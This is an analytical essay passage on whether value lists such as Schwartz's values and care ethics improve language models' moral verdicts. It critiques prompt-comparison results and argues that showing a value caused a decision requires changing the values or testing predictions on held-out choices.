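In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) tested whether standard lists of values help models reach the expected verdict. They paired each of four value systems, including Rokeach's, Schwartz's and moral foundations theory, with each of eight ethical theories and compared all 32 pairs on two models, using four sets of moral questions. Schwartz's values with care ethics, which emphasises empathy and relationships, had the highest average accuracy, at 62.7%. Moral foundations with deontology reached 62.3%. Accuracy varied by six or seven points around each average, so the top pair had no clear advantage.

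They tested the winning pair on 12 open models with 3 billion to 123 billion parameters, alongside two prompts that listed no values. The table shows the average improvement over asking only for a verdict.

| Prompt | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Give reasons, then a verdict | 3.6 |
| Reason with Schwartz's values and care ethics | 3.7 |
| Reason from first principles | 7.3 |

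Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that explicit moral structure improves models' decisions, and they count the Schwartz prompt among the most successful. However, their results give little evidence that value lists in particular help. Prompting with Schwartz's values and care ethics improved accuracy by only 0.1 points more than asking for reasons alone, and the most successful prompt used no value list. The experiment did not test a value system without an ethical theory. Accuracy was measured as agreement with the datasets' answers, so a value list might still improve explanations without improving the score.

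### Whether a value label explains anything

Suppose the robot tells Annie, "I told your son because I value your security." If the only evidence that it values her security is that it told him, this explanation merely redescribes the decision. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) give an account of values in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* In their view, agents use values to rank options, and values motivate their choices. They describe a customer who could easily steal an expensive book unnoticed. If she is honest, she will rank buying the book, or leaving without it, above stealing it. Her honesty explains her choice because it helped determine that ranking. This suggests that the robot's explanation also needs evidence that valuing Annie's security helped determine how it ranked its options.

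The best evidence that a value affected a decision comes from changing the values and leaving everything else the same. If Annie's robot keeps the secret once its designers rank privacy above security, the ranking affected its decision. If it still tells her son because the count of missed doses has reached three, "security" only described the decision. Swoboda and Lauwaert report that agents with a model of morality behaved more ethically in text-based games than agents without one. This broader comparison shows that the moral model affected behaviour in general, but to explain a single decision, a researcher would have to repeat it without the value in question.

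When nobody can alter the agent, its label should at least predict decisions that weren't used to choose the label. A few decisions can rule out most of the six possible strict orderings of three values, but sixty values have so many orderings that one will probably fit almost any short record of behaviour. Anyone who infers an ordering from court cases or a robot's past choices should therefore set some aside for testing. The label should also be specific enough that a decision could contradict it. "Well-being" could describe telling Annie's son, which protects her health, or keeping quiet, which spares her distress, so it cannot explain why the robot chose one over the other.

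By these standards, most research on language models describes the values in their answers without establishing what caused the answers. This includes Anthropic's work identifying 3,307 values and the finding that models often mention autonomy. The value profiles provide better evidence, because supplying them changed the models' judgements. But this shows only that models respond to values in a prompt. A model that mentions a value unasked may have reached its verdict some other way.

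One prompt in *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) has the model analyse a scenario using Schwartz's values, then apply care ethics and check whether the result matches its initial choice. Because the model has already made a choice, it may use care ethics to justify that choice instead of testing it. A researcher could check for this by giving the care-ethics instructions first in half of the trials and comparing the verdicts.
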